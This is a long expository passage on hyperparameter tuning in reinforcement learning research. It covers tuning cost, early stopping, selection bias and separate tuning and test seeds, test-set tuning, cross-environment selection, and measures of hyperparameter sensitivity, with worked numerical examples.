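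The choice of datasets also affects which algorithm wins. On robots and mazes, ACT, which imitates the data by predicting short sequences of actions, won overall. When the researchers drew random sets of 10 datasets, a different algorithm won about 25% of the time, and with 20 datasets about 15% of the time. A large tuning budget spent on ten datasets can thus give a precise answer that would not hold on ten others. The researchers also trained a model to recommend three algorithms from the features of a dataset. The best of the three fell short of the best algorithm overall by 0.030 on average, compared with 0.091 for the best of the three algorithms with the highest average scores.

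### Charging for the search

Tang and Zhang, in *Position*, argue that comparisons should count the resources used for tuning as part of what a method requires. For contrast, they begin with supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Researchers can train a model with each hyperparameter setting on the same half of the examples and test them all on the other half. The number of examples needed to choose well among *M* settings grows only with the logarithm of *M*. With *k* values for each of *m* hyperparameters, *M* is *kᵐ* and its logarithm is proportional to *m*, so going from two hyperparameters to four roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

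In online reinforcement learning, the agent for each hyperparameter setting gathers its own experience, so *T* episodes split evenly among *M* settings give each one *T*/*M*. Training every setting for as long as a single one would therefore take *M* times as many episodes. With three values per hyperparameter, trying every combination of four hyperparameters instead of two takes nine times as many.

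Tang and Zhang prove that no tuner can avoid this in general. A tuner that treats the algorithm as a black box cannot guarantee, with probability above one half, a better result than the best setting would reach in 2*T*/*M* episodes. This is because one good setting may look exactly like the bad ones until it has trained for that long. With 81,000 episodes and 81 settings, 2*T*/*M* is 2,000. The tuner can train only about 40 settings for that long, so it misses the good one about half the time.

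Tuning in reinforcement learning differs from tuning in supervised learning in the data it needs, not the computation. Training 81 image classifiers takes 81 times as much computing as training one, and the same is true of training 81 simulated walking robots. The argument therefore applies mainly where experience is hard to collect, and it does not apply to offline reinforcement learning, where all settings share one dataset.

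From this, Tang and Zhang derive the *effective sample complexity*, the number of settings multiplied by the number of episodes the best setting needs to reach a target score. Suppose a complex method has 81 settings and reaches the target in *T* episodes, while a simpler one has 9 settings and needs 5*T*. The complex method learns five times as fast, but its effective sample complexity is 81*T*, compared with 45*T* for the simpler one.

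Their other measure, the *effective area under the curve*, adds up the reward earned in the first *T*/*M* episodes of the best setting and multiplies the total by *M*. With a budget of 3 million steps, the length of one of their runs, a method with 81 settings is scored on only about the first 37,000 steps of its best setting.

They compared three algorithms on five simulated robots, with three values per hyperparameter and ten runs per setting:

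| Algorithm | Tuned hyperparameters | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Policy learning rate, entropy coefficient | 9 |
| Vanilla PPO | The same, plus the critic's learning rate | 27 |
| PPO+GAE | The same as vanilla PPO, plus the advantage parameter λ | 81 |

GRPO, which is popular for training language models, has no critic, and here it scores each episode by comparing its return with the average of the others. When the researchers compared best settings without counting tuning, PPO+GAE came first, vanilla PPO second and GRPO last. When they counted tuning, vanilla PPO came first on both measures. GRPO was still last despite having the fewest settings, and on two robots it never reached the target, so its effective cost there was infinite.

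The ranking depends on the grid. With five values per hyperparameter instead of three, PPO+GAE would have five times as many settings to try as vanilla PPO, rather than three times as many, even though the algorithms would be the same. The grid also left out some of the values that Schulman and colleagues had used for PPO on similar robots, namely a learning rate of 0.0003, an entropy coefficient of 0 and a λ of 0.95. Fixing λ at 0.95 would leave PPO+GAE with 27 settings, the same number as vanilla PPO.

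Tang and Zhang partly address this in a second experiment, in which they tuned some hyperparameters separately for each of five robots and kept the others the same for all five. Tuning only one or two per robot usually gave the best effective scores. However, they chose the fixed values using the same five robots, and the measure does not account for that search.

### Stopping bad trials early

The theorem allows a setting to start badly and later become the best, so a tuner can never safely stop a trial early. If early results predict later ones, tuning takes much less compute.

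Instead of training all 81 of the complex method's settings for *T* episodes each, a tuner could train them for *T*/81 episodes, keep the best third, train those for *T*/27, and so on until one setting has trained for the full *T*. Each of the five rounds uses at most *T* episodes, so the whole search uses at most 5*T* instead of 81*T*. The same procedure for the simple method, with 9 settings and 5*T* episodes each, takes three rounds and uses 15*T* episodes instead of 45*T*, so the complex method now needs fewer episodes than the simple one.

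This relies on choosing among settings after about 1% of training, which is risky. If the tuner waits until a ninth of the way through training and then keeps the best third of the settings at each of two checks, tuning takes 27*T* for the complex method and 15*T* for the simple one, so the simple method again needs less. Which method needs less tuning therefore depends on how early in training bad settings can be identified.

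When Eimer and colleagues varied PPO's hyperparameters across several tasks, good settings tended to learn quickly and bad ones fell behind soon after training began. Scores also changed fairly smoothly as a hyperparameter moved away from its best value. Individual seeds were less predictable, so dropping a setting early because of one run can still eliminate a good one.

They then tested search tools against hand-tuned baselines. The tasks were three simulated robots, with PPO, and three Procgen games, whose levels change from episode to episode, with a specialised algorithm called IDAAC. IDAAC's designers had tuned it with 810 runs, while the search tools got either 16 or 64. Eimer and colleagues repeated every search three times and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

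| Method | Robots, 16 runs | Robots, 64 runs | Procgen, 16 runs | Procgen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

DEHB thus beat the Procgen baseline on average with less than a twelfth of its budget. Random search ranked below the baseline throughout. PB2 and BGT, which both change settings during training, were mostly worse too, though PB2 matched the Procgen baseline with 16 runs. The same budget comparison isn't possible for the robots, because the paper that supplied the PPO baseline did not report its tuning. The researchers also tuned across five seeds. If every candidate trained on all five, DEHB's 64 runs mean 320 trainings, and the saving is smaller unless the baseline's 810 runs count seeds too.

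Results on six tasks can't disprove a theorem about the worst case, but they suggest that multiplying the number of settings by the full length of a run often overstates the compute used for tuning. A fairer measure is the number of steps the search actually ran, including those in trials it stopped early. Researchers should apply the same stopping rule to both methods and check that it doesn't eliminate settings that improve slowly at first, for instance by letting a few stopped trials finish.

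### Equal budgets for language models

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning often report equal budgets, but these usually cover training at one hyperparameter setting. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares its new method, T²-GRPO, with PPO and GRPO in training agents to act as caregivers. Each method got 1,000 training scenarios, the same number of trajectories and about 3.3 hours per seed on 16 GPUs. All three used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a clipping range of 0.2 and four passes over the data. The comparison shows which method does better at that setting, but it favours whichever method the setting suits.

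*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also fixes all other training parameters when it compares algorithms for an agent that searches for information. REINFORCE, an old and simple policy-gradient method, was the most stable and needed the least reasoning per question. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of models that call software tools in several languages, gave GRPO and PPO identical rewards and training budgets. At each method's best checkpoint, GRPO produced the correct call 66.9% of the time and PPO 58.4%. The researchers attribute the gap to the way GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. They may be right, but even with equal training, the shared settings may have suited one algorithm better than the other.

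*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) deliberately tunes the baseline more than the RL method. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates many answers and then trains only on the correct ones. The researchers tried nine settings of the baseline on each of three sets of prompts, 27 runs in total, but used a single GRPO recipe from earlier work without tuning it. This would make it hard to attribute a GRPO win to a badly tuned baseline, but a baseline win would be harder to interpret because tuning might have helped GRPO too.

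In two of the three comparisons, both methods used 19,200 generated answers. In the third, the paper's main comparison, the baseline had 14,016, or 27% fewer. These totals don't include tuning, where Tang and Zhang's point about sharing data applies. The baseline generates its answers before training, so all nine settings can reuse them. GRPO generates new answers as it learns, so trying nine settings would take 172,800 answers, nine times as many as a single run. If both methods were limited to the same number of answers, GRPO could try only one setting.

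*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) tunes every method, with extensive sweeps for GRPO, PPO and DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The main comparison uses the run with the largest reward gain from each sweep, so it compares the methods at their best settings. The paper also plots every run in the sweeps, so readers can count the trials for each method and see how much its lead depends on its best run.

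## Separating the runs that choose a setting from the runs that are reported

A larger tuning budget finds better settings, but it also makes a lucky high score more likely. If a researcher tries 50 settings and reports the highest score, that score includes whatever luck helped the setting rank first. This overestimate is called *selection bias*. Running the chosen setting again on new seeds and reporting only those scores removes it.

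### How much the best score overstates

Suppose all 50 settings are equally good and the researcher runs each one once. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest will lie on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true mean. With ten runs per setting, each average is about 3.2 times less noisy (√10), and the overstatement falls to 0.71. The table gives the expected overstatement in standard deviations of a single run:

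| Equally good settings | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.59 |

If a method's runs on the walker have a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of 50 single runs overstates its return by about 1,100 points, and the best of 50 ten-run averages overstates it by about 360.

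Real settings differ in quality, which reduces the bias because a clearly better setting doesn't need luck to win. The bias is largest among nearly equal settings, which are common once a search has narrowed to a good region. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers can keep raising the reported score of an unchanged algorithm by trying more settings. Doing this with their own algorithm misleads readers, while doing it with a baseline makes the baseline look too strong and may lead them to discard a useful idea.

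When researchers compare methods by their best settings, selection inflates both scores. The inflation cancels on average only if the methods have similar numbers of settings, runs per setting and noise. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each is run once on each of 50 settings. If their scores have standard deviations of 300 and 600, their best scores will be too high by about 675 and 1,350 points, so the noisier method will appear better by about 675 points.

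A worst-versus-best comparison is biased against the method whose worst setting is used, because method A's lowest score tends to be unluckily low and method B's highest luckily high. Suppose each method has 50 settings, and every setting of A is truly 3 standard deviations better than every setting of B. With one run per setting, A's lowest score averages 0.75 standard deviations above B's true mean and B's highest averages 2.25, so A usually fails. With ten runs averaged per setting, A's lowest score averages 2.29 and B's highest 0.71, so A usually passes.

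Rerunning only those two settings on new seeds can bias the comparison the other way, in A's favor. A's lowest-scoring setting may not be its true worst, and B's highest-scoring setting may not be its true best, so A's new score minus B's will tend to be larger than the difference between A's true worst and B's true best. The earlier test of every pair avoids this problem because it does not select a pair.

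### Choosing on some seeds and reporting others

For any claim about a tuned method, the remedy is to keep two lists of seeds:

1. Before the search, write down the tuning seeds and the test seeds, with no overlap. For example, use seeds 0 to 9 for tuning and 100 to 129 for testing.
2. Run the whole search on the tuning seeds, for the new method and the baselines alike.
3. Choose one setting per method by a rule fixed in advance, and record it.
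4. Run each chosen setting on all the test seeds.
5. Report only the test scores, including the bad ones.

A researcher who adjusts a setting after seeing the test scores has used the test seeds for tuning and needs new seeds for the reported runs.

The seeds should cover every source of chance, which in the recipe that Eimer and colleagues recommend includes the network's initial weights, the environment's starting states, any randomness inside the environment, and the search tool itself. They also ask researchers to publish both the tuning seeds and the test seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu explain in a summary of that work, *Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually*, that if a paper omits its tuning seeds, anyone who reuses its settings for a baseline may test on the same seeds by accident. This could easily happen, because low numbers such as 0 to 4 are an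 obvious choice for both tuning and testing.

### What two-stage tuning costs

Patterson and colleagues call this a two-stage procedure and consider it a reasonable place to start, much better than tuning and reporting on the same runs. But they note that it discards all the runs from the search and doesn't account for the chance that the search picked the wrong setting. With 10 runs per setting in the search and 100 for the winner, the final confidence interval is narrow, but it describes only the chosen setting. A better setting may have scored poorly by chance in its 10 runs, so the procedure tends to underestimate the best score the method could reach.

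How much this matters depends on the question. The two-stage score isn't too low for someone who runs the same search, because they will also end up with whichever setting it picks. But a repeat of the search might pick a different setting, and the narrow interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole hyperparameter search many times with new seeds and reporting the average and spread of the results. Because this takes a lot of compute, they also propose *bootstrapped two-stage tuning*, which takes less. The researcher runs each setting *N* times, then draws *N* of that setting's runs at random with repeats allowed, averages them, and records the highest average across settings. Repeating the draw many times takes almost no compute because it needs no new training. Patterson and colleagues suggest that 10 runs per setting may be enough, whereas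 a study of sensitivity might need 30.

| Procedure | Training runs | With 50 settings |
|---|---|---|
| One search, report its best average | settings × 10 | 500 |
| Two-stage | settings × 10, plus 100 for the winner | 600 |
| Whole search repeated 100 times | settings × 10 × 100 | 50,000 |
| Bootstrapped two-stage tuning | settings × 10 | 500 |

Repetition, as Patterson and colleagues describe it, measures the spread but does not remove the bias, although they present it as a way to do so. Each repeat records the highest of several noisy averages, so the results are too high on average. Resampling makes this worse because it adds more noise. For 50 equally good settings with ten runs each, the overstatement would rise from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.0.

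The researcher can fix this by choosing the setting using the runs drawn and scoring it using the runs left out, which played no part in the choice. Drawing ten times with replacement from a setting's ten runs leaves out about 3.5 of them on average. The change requires no extra training, but each choice then rests on fewer runs.

### How far scores can fall on new seeds

In the searches described in the previous section, Eimer and colleagues used seeds 0 to 4 for tuning and seeds 5 to 14 for testing, and they published scores for both sets. Bigfish is one of the Procgen games, and Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

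| Task | Search | Tuning seeds | New seeds | Hand-tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | PB2, 16 runs | 26.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Bigfish | PB2, 64 runs | 10.5 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Bigfish | DEHB, 16 runs | 7.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Ant | Random search, 16 runs | 2,515 | 5,165 | 3,448 |
| Ant | Random search, 64 runs | 6,344 | 669 | 3,448 |
| HalfCheetah | Random search, 64 runs | 7,891 | 950 | 6,904 |

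With 16 runs, PB2's score on Bigfish was about eight times higher on the tuning seeds than on new ones. A paper that reported the tuning score would have claimed nearly four times the baseline's score, although the same setting reaches only half the baseline's score on new seeds. PB2 may add to the problem by repeatedly copying its best agents over its worst during training, because the winning network then builds on a series of lucky agents that a rerun won't have.

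Random search had equally large drops on both robots with 64 runs. These are hard to explain by selection alone if each tuning score was an average over five seeds, because a setting that averages 950 on HalfCheetah would have had to do very well on almost all five tuning seeds, in search after search. Each candidate may have had fewer than five runs, or the reruns may have differed from the search in some other way. Scores also rose on new seeds in two rows, which selection cannot cause, so the averages contain plenty of ordinary noise. Whatever the causes, a researcher who looked only at the tuning scores would have reached the wrong conclusion about random search on both robots.

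Using more tuning seeds helped in some cases. On Acrobot, where lower scores are better, random search with one tuning seed scored 78 in tuning and 137 on new seeds. With ten tuning seeds, the gap closed, with scores of 108 in tuning and 100 on new seeds. DEHB's gap stayed large. It scored 71 in tuning and 341 on new seeds with one tuning seed, and 156 and 465 with ten. Eimer and colleagues found that using more than three tuning seeds generally made test scores worse, and they argue that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. Their checklist still recommends at least five.

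### When the second stage also chooses

Some researchers rerun a shortlist of hyperparameter settings instead of only the best one. Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CCRL, which lets one policy update account for several consecutive decisions. They compared it with PPO on a chain of four to six stages. At each stage before the last, the agent can leave with a reward of 1 or continue with a reward of −5. At the last stage, it chooses between two actions with rewards of 100 and −80.

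For each chain length, they tried 1,296 PPO settings and 3,456 CCRL settings for each number of decisions that an update could cover. They ranked the settings on 10 tuning seeds, reran the top 12 on 300 new seeds, and reported the one with the highest average final return. The reported score comes from the same 300 seeds used to make that final choice.

The remaining bias is small. PPO's reported score on the four-stage chain was 0.939, where 1 is optimal, with a standard error of 0.013. The highest of 12 equally good averages is expected to lie about 1.63 standard errors above the truth, so the bias is at most about 0.02 if all 12 settings are similarly noisy. On the longer chains, where PPO scored 0.920 and 0.916, the limit is about 0.024. CCRL scored 1.000 on every chain when its updates covered the whole length. Its standard error rounds to zero, so choosing the best setting could hardly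 have inflated its score. Correcting the bias would therefore lower PPO's score and widen CCRL's lead.

Ranking the settings on 10 seeds is a bigger concern. Deshmukh and colleagues note that a run on this task usually either solves the chain or collapses into leaving early, so an average of 0.939 implies that about 6% of PPO's runs failed. A setting with that failure rate has a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of having no failures in ten tuning seeds, so ten seeds cannot reliably distinguish it from a setting that never fails. The ranking also used the average return over all of training, which favours settings that learn quickly. A slightly slower PPO setting that always solves the chain could have missed the top 12, and leaving it out would favour CCRL.

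Running the top 100 settings on 50 more seeds before drawing up the shortlist would address the problem. This would add 5,000 runs to the 16,560 that PPO's search took per chain length, and a setting that fails 6% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a failure. Running the final choice on another 300 seeds would remove the smaller bias and add less than 2% to the search's runs.

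In the same paper's comparison on four standard control tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues report scores from seeds 0 to 99 but don't list the tuning seeds. The ten tuning seeds they used for the chain all lie between 7 and 53. If they reused those seeds here, a tenth of the reported runs also helped choose the settings, and the reported averages contain about a tenth of the tuning runs' bias.

### Tuning on the test set in supervised learning

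If the same procedure inflates every method's scores, the ranking of the methods might still be correct. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested this for classifiers. Researchers normally choose hyperparameters on one part of the data, the validation set, and report accuracy on another, the test set.

They used five benchmarks and eight models on each. MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10 involve recognising digits and small pictures. The other three involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each model on each benchmark, they split the data afresh 30 times and trained the model with 30 random hyperparameter settings each time. From each set of 30 trained models, they picked one setting by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy,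 so the two choices differed only in the selection rule. In total they trained 36,000 models.

| Benchmark | Gain from choosing on the test set (percentage points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Models that overtook a rival when only they used the test set | Change in ranking when all eight did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 3 of 8 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 1 of 8 | None |
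| RTE | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 5 of 8 | None |
| MRPC | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 5 of 8 | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| CoLA | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 4 of 8 | One neighbouring pair swapped |

Tuning on the test set raised the average accuracy of all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In 35 of them, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the two pairs of models that swapped ranks differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points.

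When only one model was tuned on the test set, 18 of 40 overtook a rival that had beaten them under fair tuning. Measuring the gain in standard deviations understates it, because an average of 30 runs is about 5.5 times less noisy than a single run. A gain of half a standard deviation is therefore nearly three standard errors, enough to produce a convincing false win. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence either way because the models' scores were too far apart for tuning to reorder them.

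The gain also disappeared on new data. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 new, similar images, those chosen on the test set did not beat those chosen on the validation set by more than the ordinary variation between runs. They don't recommend tuning on the test set, but they argue that researchers who do it should say so and that comparing two methods tuned this way can still be meaningful.

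### How far this carries over to reinforcement learning

The result depends on conditions that often don't hold in reinforcement learning comparisons. All eight models had the same number of settings, and test-set tuning raised their scores by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning methods can differ greatly in noise, so selection may raise one method's score much more than another's. Fregonara and colleagues also used only random search, and they acknowledge that search tools that learn from earlier trials might overfit more.

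Researchers may reuse a classifier's test set because it has a limited number of examples, but a simulator can produce new episodes indefinitely. Reporting the tuning runs instead of running new ones therefore saves only computation.

Choosing a setting and reporting results in the same environment is the closer parallel to test-set tuning, and it is standard practice. For example, a researcher tunes a walking agent on Walker2D and then reports its return on Walker2D. Using new seeds for the reported runs doesn't change this. The score is a fair estimate of how the tuned method does on that robot, but it overstates what a user should expect on a different robot without a new search. If the goal is only to solve that simulation, Patterson and colleagues accept tuning on it as long as researchers count the tuning, and the resources it uses, as part of the algorithm.

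### Tuning on some environments and testing on others

Researchers can choose a setting on one group of environments and report its scores on another. An early proposal for the Atari benchmark was to tune on five of 57 games and use the same setting for the rest. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* notes that this has become less common and that many papers now tune and report on the same games. It recommends keeping the groups separate and comparing algorithms only on the games not used for tuning.

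How the environments are split can affect the result. The same paper compares DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and finds that their ranking can change dramatically. Patterson and colleagues add that researchers know little about how to choose good tuning environments. Swapping the groups is a partial remedy. With ten environments, a researcher can run every setting in all ten, choose the best on the first five and report it on the other five, then do the reverse. This tests on every environment and needs no more runs than tuning on all ten would. The best setting may differ between the two halves, which is worth reporting because it shows how much the choice depends on the environments.

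Scores from this kind of test will usually be lower than with tuning in each environment, as they were when the JumpStart study used defaults taken from other environments. A benchmark that requires one setting for all environments (see the next section) is stricter in one way, but that setting is chosen using the same environments that are scored.

Researchers in supervised learning routinely choose hyperparameters by *cross-validation*, training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. Patterson and colleagues say reinforcement learning has no equivalent. An agent's data depends on its own actions, so a held-out batch collected by one policy doesn't directly show what another would earn. When it is impractical to try settings on the real system, such as a data centre's cooling, they mention learning a simulator from logged data and tuning in that. The tuning is only as reliable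 as the simulator, and accurate simulators are hard to learn.

### When there are no returns to tune on

The problem is harder in offline reinforcement learning, because measuring a setting's return requires running its policy in the environment, which may be impractical or unsafe. In that case, splitting the seeds into two groups doesn't help, because neither group's returns can be measured.

This matters for IQL, one of the stronger methods in the comparisons above. Its *expectile* hyperparameter sets how far its estimate of a situation's value leans towards the better actions in the dataset. At 0.5, the estimate is a plain average. At 0.9, actions that turn out better than the estimate count nine times as much as those that turn out worse. In *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis*, Zhao and Chen (2026) note that the best value often depends on the task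 and dataset, and that different values can lead to policies of very different quality.

Researchers have proposed substitutes that need only the dataset. Some estimate a policy's return from logged data, while others compare learned value functions or check whether a critic's predictions are consistent from one step to the next. Zhao and Chen train several critics with different expectiles and combine them instead of choosing one. In each state, their method gives more weight to critics that sharply separate good actions from ordinary ones, and less to critics whose predictions violate a mathematical relation implied by the expectile. They report that this improves the final policies without tuning for each task.

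They could establish that only by measuring how the policies performed on benchmark tasks, and a user with a new dataset has no such check. Many published offline scores come from settings that researchers chose by running policies in a simulator, so those scores depend on the online test budgets described in the previous section.

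## Measuring how sensitive a method is to its hyperparameters

A tuned score shows how well a method can do after a hyperparameter search, but not how much it relied on the search. Two methods with the same tuned score can be very different choices for someone who can run only a few trials, or none. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this reliance, and their results don't always agree because each measure suits a different kind of user.

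### Plotting one hyperparameter

The simplest tool is a *sensitivity curve*, a plot of score against one hyperparameter, which researchers also use to check a search range. The curve for a learning rate is often a hill, because the agent learns too slowly at low values and becomes unstable at high ones. If the hill is broad, a rough guess at the learning rate is good enough.

A sensitivity curve covers only one environment, and a value that works there may fail elsewhere. For their cross-environment benchmark, Patterson and colleagues plotted DQN's score against its learning rate in six small tasks. DQN looked easy to tune on Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, three common test problems. In Puddle World, where the agent crosses a small map while avoiding puddles, DQN worked with a range of learning rates, but few of those rates also worked well in Cartpole. In Lunar Lander, its score depended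 heavily on the learning rate.

A curve of average scores can also hide differences in reliability. On Cartpole, DQN's best runs used a learning rate of about 0.001 and its average score was highest at about 0.002, but complete failures were least likely at about 0.008.

Sensitivity curves become unmanageable as the number of hyperparameters grows. Each curve varies one hyperparameter and holds the others fixed, and its peak can move when those fixed values change. With four hyperparameters and five values of each, there are 500 possible curves per environment. Adkins and colleagues add that researchers have no established way to combine curves from several environments.

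### Tuned scores minus fixed scores

Adkins and colleagues therefore reduce sensitivity to one number, the amount a method loses when it must use the same setting everywhere:

sensitivity = (1/*E*) Σₑ maxₕ S(*e*, *h*) − maxₕ (1/*E*) Σₑ S(*e*, *h*)

S(*e*, *h*) is the normalised score of setting *h* in environment *e*, and *E* is the number of environments. The first term averages the best score in each environment. The second is the highest average score that any single setting achieves across environments. The difference is never negative, because someone tuning separately for each environment can always choose the same setting for all of them. It is zero if one setting is best in every environment.

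The scores need a common scale first. In their experiment, good PPO settings averaged a return of about 2,312 over training on HalfCheetah and about 33 on Swimmer, so a 2% change on HalfCheetah would outweigh everything that happened on Swimmer. Adkins and colleagues pool the scores of all the algorithms and settings in one environment, find the 5th and 95th percentiles (p₅ and p₉₅), and compute

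S = (score − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅).

If p₅ is 200 and p₉₅ is 2,200, a return of 1,800 becomes 0.8. Returns below p₅ become negative, and returns above p₉₅ become greater than 1. A single extreme result affects these percentiles less than it affects the lowest and highest scores. However, the scale depends on which algorithms and settings are in the pool, so a sensitivity of 0.2 in one study is not comparable with 0.2 in another.

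Here is an invented example with two methods, two environments and three settings each:

| Setting | P, environment 1 | P, environment 2 | P, average | Q, environment 1 | Q, environment 2 | Q, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With per-environment tuning, P scores (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925 and Q scores (0.70 + 0.76)/2 = 0.73. With one fixed setting, P's best average is 0.65 and Q's is 0.70. Sensitivity is the per-environment score minus the fixed-setting score, which is 0.925 − 0.65 = 0.275 for P and 0.73 − 0.70 = 0.03 for Q.

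If a user must run one setting in both environments, Q's worst setting scores 0.68 and P's best scores 0.65, so Q passes the worst-versus-best test, but it fails the test in each environment separately.

Sensitivity needs to be reported with a score, because a method that learns nothing under any setting has a sensitivity of about zero. For this reason, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, divide sensitivity by the tuned score. This division gives 0.30 for P and 0.04 for Q. They compared SAC with six variants of its critic on 14 tasks. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, the best variant, which trains the critic on stretches of stored experience instead of single steps, lost 13.8% of its tuned score under a fixed setting, compared with 17.5% for SAC and 37.9% for PPO. The researchers centred their search ranges on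 a setting tuned for SAC. This puts their own variants at a disadvantage, which makes the gain over SAC more credible, but it may have disadvantaged PPO too.

### Normalisation in PPO

Adkins and colleagues used their measure to test the common belief that normalisation makes PPO easier to tune. Many programs normalise, or rescale, numbers inside the algorithm, such as the observations or the *advantages*, which are estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. This is unrelated to normalising scores.

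They compared plain PPO with six normalised variants on five simulated robots in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. They tested each of the seven methods with 625 hyperparameter settings and ran each setting 200 times on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs and 13 trillion steps. The last column of the table follows from the definition of sensitivity, since the best fixed setting's score is the tuned score minus the sensitivity.

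| Change to PPO | Tuned score | Sensitivity | Best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise advantages within each minibatch | Higher | Higher, but by less | Better |
| Divide advantages by the spread of recent returns (two versions) | Higher | Higher, and by more | Worse |
| Compress large values in the critic's targets | Lower | Perhaps slightly higher | Worse |
| Rescale observations (two versions) | Little change | Perhaps slightly lower | Unclear |

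No variant clearly both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Tuning every variant on each robot would have made all three kinds of advantage normalisation look like improvements. With one setting for all five robots, plain PPO would have done better than the two versions that divide by the spread of returns.

Those two versions come from work on DreamerV3, an algorithm designed to need no retuning. The technique may still work in DreamerV3 itself, which is a different algorithm tested on far more varied tasks. Adkins and colleagues also suggest that the rewards for their five robots may have been too similar in size for compressing the critic's targets to help.

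They repeated the analysis five times, leaving out one robot each time, and the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. Their treatment of failures is more debatable. They dropped any setting that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and for the remaining settings they averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. The average for a setting that diverged in 9% of its runs therefore covers only the other 91%, and is better than a user should expect.

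### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two methods can have the same sensitivity even though one needs only a new learning rate in each environment and the other needs new values for a dozen hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second measure, *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, which is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must change from one environment to the next for the method to reach 95% of its fully tuned score. The other hyperparameters keep their values from the best fixed setting.

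For Q, 95% of the tuned score is about 0.69. Its best fixed setting reaches 0.70, so Q's dimensionality is 0. P needs 0.88, but its best fixed setting reaches only 0.65. If P's three settings differ only in the learning rate, its dimensionality is 1.

In the PPO experiment, some variants gained little from tuning a fourth hyperparameter per robot, while others kept improving almost steadily up to all four. Normalisation also changed which hyperparameter to tune first. It was the advantage parameter λ for plain PPO and the critic's learning rate for the two variants that divide advantages by the spread of returns. These two variants had similar sensitivities, but one scored higher when only one or two hyperparameters could be tuned.

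The calculation needs a score for every combination of hyperparameter values, so in practice it covers only a few hyperparameters. It treats the 20 of PPO's 24 hyperparameters that were not in the grid as needing no tuning, whether or not that is true.

### How sensitivity scores can mislead

Adkins and colleagues point out several ways to distort both measures, such as adding easy environments. If a researcher adds two environments in which every setting of P scores 0.90, P's sensitivity falls from 0.275 to about 0.14, although P has not changed. Score normalisation partly counteracts this by magnifying small differences in easy environments.

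A finer grid can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Suppose it reveals a fourth setting of P that scores 0.85 and 0.90. P's tuned score stays at 0.925, but its best fixed average rises to 0.875, so its sensitivity drops to 0.05. Trying only one setting, however, always gives a sensitivity of zero. The two methods in a comparison therefore need equally thorough searches.

Noise also inflates the measure. Suppose a method has 50 settings that are all equally good in each of five environments, and each average score has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the 50 scores in each environment will be about 0.11 too high. Averaging across environments before choosing a setting cancels some of the noise, so the best fixed average will be only about 0.05 too high. The method will seem to have a sensitivity of about 0.06, twice Q's, when its true sensitivity is zero. The 200 runs per setting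 in the PPO experiment make this error small, but a study with three or five runs needs separate seeds for tuning and testing.

### Scores under randomly drawn settings

Jordan, Cohen and Thomas (2018), in *Using Cumulative Distribution Based Performance Analysis to Benchmark Models*, proposed measuring how well a method performs for someone who cannot search for good hyperparameters and just picks a plausible setting. Each run draws a new setting and a new seed, and the researcher plots the distribution of all the scores. They suggested summarising the distribution by the average of its top 10%, or by counting only scores above a minimum that the task requires.

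Like Teja S and colleagues, they want each algorithm's designers to specify how to sample its hyperparameters, because the ranges can determine the outcome. Their own experiment still involved judgement. For a pendulum task, they took one algorithm's ranges from the literature and PPO's from its original paper, then adjusted PPO's slightly to suit the task.

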